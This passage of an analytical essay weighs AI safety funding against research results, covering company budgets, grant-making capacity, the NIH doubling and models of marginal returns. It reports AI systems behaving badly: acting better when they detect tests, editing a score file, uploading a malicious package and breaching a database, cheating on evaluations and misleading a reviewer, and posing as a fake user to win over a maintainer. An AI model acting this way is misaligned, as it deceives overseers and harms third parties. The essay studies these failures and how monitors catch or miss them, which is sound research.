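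Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so money is not what limits the company. A government grant to Anthropic for safety research would mostly replace money it could already spend, so public funds would probably achieve more elsewhere. The filing also lists about 5,300 staff. If 6% of them worked on safety, that would be about 320 people, though the true share is probably higher because safety research relies more on people.

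A similar calculation for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta would require a similar breakdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its figures as a way to show governments and the public what happens inside such companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that every leading company regularly report how it divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would also have to look for undeclared computing power, since a company could otherwise report a high safety share by counting only some of its chips.

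### The total, and what to compare it with

The identified funding for 2026 totals about $2.7 billion. Philanthropy supplies $1.8 billion, Anthropic's computing power accounts for $0.7 to $0.8 billion, and the AI Security Institute's new money and Nvidia's pledge add another $0.1 to $0.2 billion. The total omits Anthropic's salaries, the Institute's existing budget and everything other AI companies spend, but includes many grants that do not pay for research. It could be half or double the true figure.

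Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated that about $9 million was spent on AI safety research in 2017. Philanthropic spending alone was about 60 times that in 2025, which is equivalent to average growth of 67% a year.

The money for AI safety still looks small next to what companies are investing in AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 plan works out to about $2 billion a day, which is more than the whole year's philanthropic money for AI safety. But this comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research, because capital spending pays mostly for buildings and machines that will serve customers, and some of Amazon's pays for warehouses.

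Anthropic's division of research computing is a fairer comparison, at about $16 for other research for every $1 for safety research. Even that ratio doesn't prove that safety research is short of money, because training a large model costs more than much safety research does, so equal spending would not mean equal effort.

### Proposals for a fixed share

Several prominent people have asked companies to reserve a fixed share of their resources for safety. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The pledge did not cover computing power acquired later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only 1.25% of the total after four years.

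OpenAI gave the work to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and the company broke up the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. No outside auditor checked whether OpenAI kept the pledge, and the company faced no penalty for breaking it.

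In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. No major government has required this. In April 2025, Hinton suggested to CBS News that companies use about a third of their computing power for safety. CBS asked the leading companies what share they used, and none gave a number.

On the estimate above, a third of Anthropic's research computing would cost $3.7 to $4.4 billion a year, five to six times what it spends now. A rule like this at one company would therefore provide more than twice as much as all the philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026, which is the best argument for the proposal. The rule would also put the resources where the most capable models are, and the amount would grow automatically as companies bought more chips.

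The weakness is that a company chooses what to call safety research. It could relabel work it was doing anyway, or give its safety teams computing power they have no good use for. Gan uses a mathematical model to examine the narrower question of whether a company should commit to a share before it knows how productive safety research will be. In the cases he tests, committing early has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. He also finds that using more of the safety computing power early is better, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer. Both results depend on assumptions about how safety research works that nobody has measured.

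A newer version of the idea limits capability research instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. Research that doesn't advance capability rises from 4% to 11%, and most of the rest goes to customers. Under such a cap, the company can sell the computing power it frees up, so it doesn't have to give safety researchers more than they can use.

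### How fast researchers could use more money

Funding could soon grow much faster than it has so far. thezvi mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If the company reached the $2 trillion valuation it may seek, that stake would be worth $100 billion on paper. Giving away 5% of the stake each year would mean spending $5 billion, nearly three times what the eleven philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. The fund might spend little of that on safety research, but money may not remain the scarcest resource.

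People are already scarce. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time technical researchers and about 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. Philanthropic giving in 2025 came to about $500,000 for each of those 1,100 people, and the 2026 forecast would raise that to $1.6 million if nobody new had joined. Many of them work for AI companies and need no grants, so the amount per person outside the companies is higher.

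A single organisation can expand quickly. FAR.AI planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. But an organisation can hire from other safety groups, while the field as a whole grows only when newcomers arrive, and experienced people have to train them. If a third of researchers can supervise, each supervisor takes on two newcomers a year, and half the newcomers stay, the field grows by a third each year. At that rate it takes nearly four years to triple, however much money is available.

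Training new researchers takes months to years. MATS, a Berkeley programme, pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, which may be enough to turn a strong programmer into a useful junior colleague. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more, which is too slow for the short timeline. However, short programmes are less likely to produce people who can decide which research is worth doing. AI agents could ease the shortage if they can do safety research well, which depends on what such research has produced so far.

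Grant-makers are scarce too. The 109 people in the table would each have to give away about $16 million in 2026, whereas the same number of people would have had to give away about $5 million each in 2025. Coefficient made 226 public grants in 2025, averaging $1.8 million. Giving away $1 billion at that average would take about 565 grants, or eight for each member of its AI safety staff, up from three in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has two people to give away an expected $250 million.

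The easiest way to distribute more money is to make larger grants to organisations the funder already knows. This is quick, but it favours established ideas, and nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will work. Manifund, a small online platform, instead lets individual grant-makers decide on their own, sometimes within days. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. This method suits untested people and projects, but giving away $1 billion at that average would take almost 40,000 grants.

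Researchers outside the companies can buy chips more easily than one might expect. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest belongs to other firms, some of which rent it out. But Nvidia's $50 million a year for British researchers is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every day in the first half of 2026.

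Access to the most capable models is harder to get because the companies that own them do not have to sell it. Outsiders can download open models or pay to use the public version of a commercial one, but studying how a model's goals form may require access to its internal workings, training data and unreleased versions. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams. Funders can pay such evaluators, but their access still depends on the company's permission or a legal requirement.

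### What happened when American medical research doubled its budget

The best-known case of rapid growth in research funding is that of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Congress doubled the NIH's budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, growth of roughly 15% a year. Universities hired scientists, built laboratories and trained more students. Then the growth stopped, and inflation began to reduce what the budget could buy.

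Applications kept rising, and by 2006 they had nearly doubled since 1998. The share that succeeded fell from about three in ten to about two in ten. Young scientists suffered most, because they had trained during the expansion and sought their first grants after it ended. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded in 2009 that a slower, steadier increase would have been better than a doubling followed by a halt.

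Because grants last several years, a halt in budget growth reduces new grants even when the budget doesn't fall. Suppose an agency awards only four-year grants and its budget grows by 15% a year. In the last year of growth, about 30% of its budget is available for new grants. If the budget then stays level, the only money for new grants comes from those that are ending, about 20% of the budget. New awards fall by a third in one year, just as the largest group of new researchers is applying.

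Safety research could face a worse version of this. Its philanthropic money may triple in one year, and more than half of the 2026 total comes from one organisation that depends mainly on one couple. Donors can reduce the risk by committing money for several years and increasing the amount gradually. A shortage of grants in 2031 would be worth accepting to have more researchers now if the short timeline is right, but on the long timeline a collapse in funding could drive away the people whose work would have mattered most.

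The comparison isn't exact, because medical research was already a huge profession in 1998 and could not easily double its staff by recruiting from elsewhere. Safety research employs hundreds of people and can recruit from the much larger profession of machine learning. It can therefore probably grow faster than 15% a year without much waste, as long as enough machine learning researchers are willing to move.

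### Persuading scientists to change subject

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how willing scientists are to change research topics. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers compared the text of those invitations with each scientist's earlier work to see how far the scientist would have to shift to apply, then looked at how the decision to apply changed with the money on offer. He found that it takes a lot of money to persuade scientists to shift even slightly from their existing work.

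A large budget buys less research than its size suggests, because some of the money compensates people for changing direction. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the NIH's targeted grants tended to be more productive, and the better research that resulted may more than make up for the extra cost.

For AI safety, this is a reason to ask people questions they can answer with skills they already have. CIFAR's grants work this way. One of its four went to Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto, who will use simulated data from high-energy physics to study how AI systems learn. A physicist can do that without retraining, whereas a $165,000 grant would probably not persuade him to abandon physics. The drawback is that the research may end up closer to the scientist's old subject than to the problem the funder cares about.

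Machine-learning researchers should find it easier to switch research topics than the biologists Myers studied. They don't have to replace animals, samples or specialised equipment, and many of the methods are the same. Pay is a bigger obstacle, since AI companies want the same people for capability research and can offer shares as well as a salary. A funder that tries to match those offers may spend much of its larger budget on raising existing researchers' pay.

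## Judging whether research so far has made AI safer

Before paying for more safety research, a funder should ask what existing research has achieved. Suppose a company's model produces false reports that it has tested its code. Research has helped if the company discovers this before customers do. It has helped more if the company can train the model to stop, and more still if that training also prevents false reports on jobs unlike those it covered. The standard for superintelligence is much harder to meet, because the method would have to work even when nobody can follow the model's work well enough to tell whether its reports are true.

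Researchers have often found and reduced faults in current AI models. They have some evidence that these fixes still work under new conditions, but very little evidence that any method would work on a system far more capable than its overseers.

### Training models not to deceive

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They were worried about scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them. They measured a simpler behaviour they called covert action, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They wrote rules against covert action and trained two OpenAI models, including o3, to reason about the rules before acting. Across more than 180 test environments unlike the training ones, o3's rate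 of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The rate of covert action fell thirtyfold in conditions the model had not trained on. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert action became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. OpenAI and Apollo therefore could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

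A model that recognises tests could seem much safer than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model recognises nine tests in ten and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the rest. Testers would measure a rate of 0.4%, about a thirtieth of the original 13%. In real work that never looked like a test, the rate would be 4%, about a third of the original.

The training also failed to completely remove hidden goals that researchers had planted in a model. The training does reduce a fault that researchers have measured, but nobody knows how much it helps outside tests.

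### Reading what a model does not write down

One way round this problem is to look inside the model. Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a method. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers find the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, next or later. They average across a thousand varied texts to separate a general readiness to mention something from the way one text happens to use it. Then, while the model works on a new task, they check which patterns are active and get a short list of the corresponding words.

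Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but the "spider" pattern is active partway through its processing. When the researchers replace that pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answers 6, so the pattern is part of how Claude reaches its answer.

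The researchers then used the method to study a well-known blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and discovers that the executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%.

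The model still refused in the other 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds, so awareness of the test was not its only reason for refusing. The original result was still misleading, because a tester who sees no blackmail in 180 runs would normally conclude that the true rate is below about 2%. The 7% rate shows that a perfect score can hide a fault, but it doesn't predict how the model would behave in a real office, because suppressing internal patterns may disturb a model in other ways.

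Anthropic has also used the method on a model it was preparing to release. During an audit, staff asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it instead edited the file that held the score. The "manipulation" pattern was active as it typed the false figures. The cheating was visible without the method, which mainly added evidence that the cheating was deliberate.

A harder trial used a model that researchers had deliberately allowed to learn to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. When it started to answer ordinary programming requests, patterns for words such as "fake" and "secretly" were active, even when the request contained no hint of anything wrong. A comparison model that had not learned to cheat showed almost none of this activity.

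However, the researchers already knew that this model was misaligned, and they chose which words to count. Someone checking a new model would not know which fault to look for. The method also covers only ideas that fit into a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass these patterns.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. But outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude without Anthropic's permission.

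### Faults that testing missed

Anthropic audits its models before release, but the audits have missed serious faults. Anthropic later examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises wrongly and left the connection open.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that belief as an honest mistake.

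After further experiments, Anthropic changed its view and concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that let it carry on with its task. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Clearer evidence during the exercise hardly changed its behavior, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic's testing before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

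Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain the improvement. As evidence, it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a separate test, but it could not find a single root cause. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to say how dangerous a 30% rate is.

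Monitoring software can sometimes stop a model that training has failed to fix. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in the company's tests. But another monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as having no real stakes.

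OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, which is therefore a significant setback. Models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety staff read those steps because they are the easiest evidence to get of what a model is trying to do. Developers would now be less likely to notice if Astra had worse aims, though harder monitoring does not mean that it does. It also means that a safety method can become less useful from one model to the next without anyone making a mistake.

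### Supervising a more capable model

Researchers call the problem of supervising a system more able than its supervisors scalable oversight. They have no superintelligence to practise on, so they use a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger one in place of the superintelligence. The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. The aim is for the strong model to do better than its teacher. Researchers measure success as

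share of gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is its score after training on the weak model's labels. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve such methods. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days for $18,000. With the illustrative scores above, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the AI agents' 79.4%.

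This is striking progress, but on a problem where the experimenters know the correct answers, so they can score each method and keep the best. If a superintelligence were working on questions that nobody can answer, C would be unknown, and no one could tell a method that recovered 97% of the gap from one that recovered 23%. People's mistakes may also be more predictable than a weak model's, and a superintelligence could learn to exploit them.

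A newer experiment comes closer to what companies would do. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. That version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

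The two models were very close in ability, though. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, a gap of about seven weeks' progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the best models. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts on the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so a fresh test might give a lower score. The experiment gives some support to a plan in which each model helps to align a slightly better one, but it can't show what would happen across a large jump in ability.

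### Automated safety research

If AI can do safety research well, the shortage of trained people matters much less. The main experiment by Chen and colleagues tested this on ten faults, including deception, power-seeking, flattery, false claims and leaks of private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to repair a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote down a method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent tried again with access to the other agents' results.

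For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

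Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw their scores and could not revise their ideas. The agents also had far more attempts, with roughly 150 scored methods per fault compared with about four human ideas. Even if every score came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be expected to beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations, so the agents may have won mainly by making more attempts.

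Trying more things is still useful when it is this cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting chips, while one researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that on problems like these, experienced researchers may be more useful for choosing what to measure than for supplying ideas. In a similar earlier study, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), a single agent reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to ignore its rules).

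The repairs may have done some damage. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't.

Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in most of these the agent had repeated the same training, hoping for a luckier score. In ten cases it copied the format of a test into the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating methods was among the reported winners. The monitor read the agents' written reasoning, where some openly described what they were doing, so it would be less effective if that reasoning became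 harder to read. Using several agents together may add another risk. In another study summarised by Anthropic, teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

The biggest limitation is that every fault in the experiment already had a test. Chen and colleagues chose such faults because a person judging an unfamiliar kind of research might not notice its errors. The faults most relevant to extinction may be rare, unknown, or visible only after an agent has worked for days. For such faults, the agents would have no score to improve, or would wait so long for each score that they could try only a few ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that, for this reason, alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

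### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the plan in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do.

Testing succeeded in this case. OpenAI found the fault before the public had the model, and gave up the revenue from a flagship product as a result. Five years earlier, there was hardly any research on how to test an AI agent for this kind of fault.

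The case was also a failure of alignment. OpenAI had published its work on covert action a year earlier and had known since July that its agents would attack another company to do well on a test. It had strong reasons to train a model that respected limits but did not manage to. This suggests that researchers are better at detecting this kind of fault than at preventing it.

Even the success has limits. A model that oversteps its instructions during a test reveals the fault, but a model that recognised the same tests might hide it and pass. Cancelling a public release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where it could help to build the next one. OpenAI also made the decision less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, when another incident would have been very damaging, so the same test result might not have stopped a release in a year without such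 an attack.

### Whether the results carry over to superintelligence

Jan Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. In *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (2026), he argues that people need only build an AI that is roughly as good as a person at alignment research and trustworthy enough for people to use its work. That AI can then help align a more capable one, so people do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. On this view, it matters a great deal that current methods work on current models, because the first automated researchers will be only somewhat more capable than those models.

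In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger accepts that today's models are mostly well aligned but thinks the difficult part has not started. People can still read and judge most of what a model produces, and companies have only begun to train models on long, open-ended tasks in which gaining resources would help. Ten months later he said there was still no plan for superintelligence, which is consistent with this view.

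Leike and Hubinger disagree less about current models than about what happens when people hand alignment research over to AI. Leike's approach depends on people recognising good alignment research when an AI produces it. This is easy when a test can score the work, but much harder when the AI offers a theory of how goals form during training, because a persuasive theory can be wrong. Errors could also build up over several generations of models. If each model had a 95% chance of passing the right goals on to its successor, those goals would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten such steps.

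Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, is more pessimistic. In his first Hinton Lecture, on 9 November 2026, he called the available fixes "promising but partial". One of his main reasons, summarised by Wiblin (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is that training rewards models for high scores, and when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

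He gave a recent example, which Field (2026) recounts in *‘Sock puppets’*. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a false identity to pose as a user and argue that the code was reasonable. This is closer to the argument for extinction than cheating on a score is, because the agent used deception to deal with people who were an obstacle to its task, although it was still pursuing the task it had been given.

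In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview published a week after the lecture, Christiano expects that better grading and removing ways to cheat will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. A combination could do better. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. But their failures would probably be related, because most approaches depend on tests that a model might recognise. Developers would also need to know which approach was working.

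Christiano's estimates of risk have risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) says that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he told Patel that the one-year risk of AI disempowering humanity was more like 10% than 1%. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would expect roughly even odds, though he hopes for better. These are personal judgements about takeover, not extinction. They rose partly because he now expects superintelligence sooner, so the rise doesn't show that alignment research has got worse.

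BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports another of his predictions, that people will soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI to review AI. Leike's plan relies on such review working. Christiano worries that the systems under review could disguise what they are doing. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative in case present methods fail completely.

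Geoffrey Irving takes a position between them. He told the interviewer Reed in June 2026 that the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

The experiments reasonably support Leike's case for the next generation or two of AI systems. But they aren't a good reason to expect the same methods to control a system far beyond human ability, which is what matters most for the risk of extinction.

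### How much of the progress came from extra funding

Even where research has worked, donors and governments can't claim all the credit, because companies fix many faults to please customers. Businesses don't want to pay for a model that invents facts, leaks private data or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Gleave (2025) notes in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that some models flattered users so much that companies had to withdraw them. At least seven of the ten faults in the August study would lose a company customers or invite lawsuits. Deception and power-seeking matter more to the argument that AI could cause extinction, but companies have some reason to fix these too, since customers don't want to use a dishonest agent.

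Companies have less commercial reason to do research that might embarrass them or has no obvious product. Owain Evans directs Truthful AI, which WhatsYourTech.ca's *Hinton Lectures warn of current and future risks from artificial intelligence* (2025) describes as a non-profit. In 2025 his team trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also behaved badly on unrelated questions. Evans calls this "emergent misalignment", according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*. OpenAI and Anthropic later studied the effect in their own models, so a small outside group changed what much larger companies worked on.

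Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 records, found three of the four hacking incidents. The company found the fourth in August, while gathering records to share with METR, which was about to investigate. It then widened its search to 481 million records.

| Result | Who produced it | Commercial reason to do it | What outside money probably added |
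|---|---|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings | OpenAI | Strong: it made chatbots useful | Little |
| Training against covert action | OpenAI and Apollo | Moderate: customers want honest agents | Independent tests; donors helped Apollo get started |
| Reading internal patterns | Anthropic | Moderate: it helps explain faults | Little directly |
| Automated repair of ten faults | Anthropic's fellowship programme | Strong for most of the faults | Little directly |
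| Discovery of emergent misalignment | Truthful AI | Weak | Most of it |
| Discovery of the fourth Claude incident | Anthropic, while preparing for METR | Weak | The outside investigation that prompted it |

The last column is a judgement, because nobody can rerun the past few years without the grants. The grants may have had indirect effects the table misses, such as training people whom companies later hired. But on this record, outside money has contributed more to finding faults and checking companies' claims than to repairing models. Companies have the models and chips needed for most of the repairs, and a reason to do them.

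A discovery that came from a grant might still have happened later without it. If Anthropic would have noticed emergent misalignment a year after Evans did, his funding brought the warning a year earlier. An extra year can be valuable when the ability of AI systems doubles several times in that period, but it is worth much less than the whole discovery.

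## Estimating how much risk an extra sum removes

Past results show a funder, at best, the average return, which is everything gained so far divided by everything spent. The decision to give more depends on the marginal return, which is how much the next sum would reduce the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field's first $100 million produced ten useful discoveries and its second $100 million produced two. The average is six per $100 million, but a funder offering a third $100 million should probably expect fewer than two. The marginal return can also be higher than the average. If the first $100 million paid for a computing centre that later projects can use for free, the next project can achieve more per dollar than the early spending did.

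Nobody has measured either return for safety research in units of risk, because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. Researchers have built models to estimate the returns instead. The estimates are only as reliable as the models' inputs, but the models show which inputs matter.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate the chance of solving a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, even to within a factor of ten. He assumes that spending achieves nothing until it reaches a fixed amount, at which point the problem is completely solved. His examples include developing fusion power and describing human values concretely, which is close to part of the alignment problem.

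Since nobody knows the price, he spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so the price is as likely to lie between $10 billion and $100 billion as between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The range runs from y, the sum already spent without success, to H, the most that a solution could plausibly cost. It starts at y because if the price were lower, people would have the solution by now.

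Now picture the range as a ruler on which every tenfold increase takes up the same length. An extra sum d moves total spending from y to y + d. The chance that it succeeds is the length of that step divided by the length of the whole ruler from y to H. Logarithms measure lengths on such a ruler, so

chance of success = ln(1 + d/y) / ln(H/y)

In an invented example, $3 billion has already been spent, the upper limit is $10 trillion and an extra $1 billion is on offer. The numerator is ln(1.333), or 0.288, and the denominator is ln(3,333), or 8.11, which gives a 3.5% chance of success. If success would remove a 10% risk of extinction, the extra $1 billion removes 0.35 percentage points of that risk.

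Each additional $1 billion is less likely to succeed than the one before. If people had already spent $30 billion without success, the next $1 billion would have only about a 0.6% chance of succeeding.

The estimate is not very sensitive to H. Lowering H from $10 trillion to $100 billion raises the estimate from 3.5% to 8.2%, and raising H to $1,000 trillion lowers it to 2.3%, so it varies less than fourfold across a ten-thousandfold range of H. Cotton-Barratt intends the method for cases where no tenfold range of prices has more than about 30% of the probability. In this example each tenfold range has 28%, just under that limit. Someone with good reason to think that alignment costs between $10 billion and $100 billion should use that belief directly.

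The formula also assumes that a solution exists. In the discussion under *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the result by the probability that one does. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 95% and is 99% confident that no sum could solve the problem in time. The extra $1 billion then removes 95% × 1% × 3.5%, or about 0.03 percentage points. That is roughly a tenth of the earlier answer, because the risk is 9.5 times as high but the chance that a solution exists is only 1%.

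Even a strong pessimist would therefore expect the funding to reduce the risk slightly. Whether a reduction of 0.03 percentage points is worth $1 billion depends on how much money we think lowering the risk is worth. But the estimated reduction depends entirely on the pessimist's remaining doubt. It would be a hundred times smaller at 99.99% confidence than at 99%, and hardly anyone can tell which of the two describes their own confidence on a question like this.

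Failure so far should also make people somewhat less confident that a solution exists. Suppose a funder initially thought there was a 50% chance that alignment was possible and that, if it was, its cost was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between $1 million and $10 trillion. Spending $3 billion without success would lower the probability that alignment is possible to about a third. Cotton-Barratt thinks a funder can usually skip this step and use their current best estimate.

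The assumption of a single price is harder to defend. Safety research covers many problems, and solving half of them might remove some of the risk. Some of the cost may also be predictable. If developers can test a solution only on a model that costs $50 billion to build, no total below $50 billion can succeed, so the formula is wrong for totals in that range. Cotton-Barratt warns of a similar problem with tasks that combine a mysterious part with a large routine part.

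### What others will spend anyway

The 3.5% figure is too high for most real decisions because it assumes that no one will spend more after the extra $1 billion. Other funders will keep spending, so the extra sum reduces the risk only if the total reaches the price before superintelligence arrives and would have fallen short without it.

Let T be the total that people would have spent by then without the extra sum. Their chance of success is ln(T/y) / ln(H/y). With the extra sum, T becomes T + d. Subtracting one from the other gives

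extra chance of success = ln(1 + d/T) / ln(H/y)

The table uses the same invented figures, plus an assumption that others spend $3 billion a year, close to the total identified for 2026.

| Time until superintelligence | Others' total by then | Extra chance of success from $1 billion | Fall in a 10% risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else spends anything more | $3 billion | 3.5% | 0.35 |
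| 2 years | $9 billion | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| 7 years | $24 billion | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 20 years | $63 billion | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The figures in the last column are proportional to the assumed level of risk. A 3% risk, the middle value for extinction within thirty years, gives about 0.015 percentage points in the seven-year row. These figures assume that every developer adopts the solution. If there is only a 50% chance of that, they halve.

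Timing matters more for alignment research than for fusion research. Cotton-Barratt estimates that a dollar for fusion research brings society about $22 of benefit, using rough guesses of $5 billion of annual spending, $1 trillion of annual benefit and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times the amount spent so far. That benefit comes mostly from getting fusion sooner. Fusion would still be valuable if it took until 2060, but a method of alignment would be worth nothing if it arrived after extinction.

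Other funders may also react. Cotton-Barratt expects little reaction in the very short term. Later, a large grant might draw others into the field or persuade them that the field has enough money. If every extra $1 billion led others to withdraw $500 million, the 3.5% in the first row would fall to 1.9%. A government can reduce this danger by making its grant conditional on others keeping up their spending, though it would have trouble checking what they would have spent without the grant.

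### Time and the order of the work

The table implies that $1 billion does more if superintelligence is two years away than if it is twenty years away, because less other work will have been done. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a comparison between research for AI that arrives within twenty years and research for AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. He multiplied three ratios, using the median guesses of a few colleagues:

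- AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the early period as in the later one;
- present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case;
- the later case would eventually receive ten times as much work.

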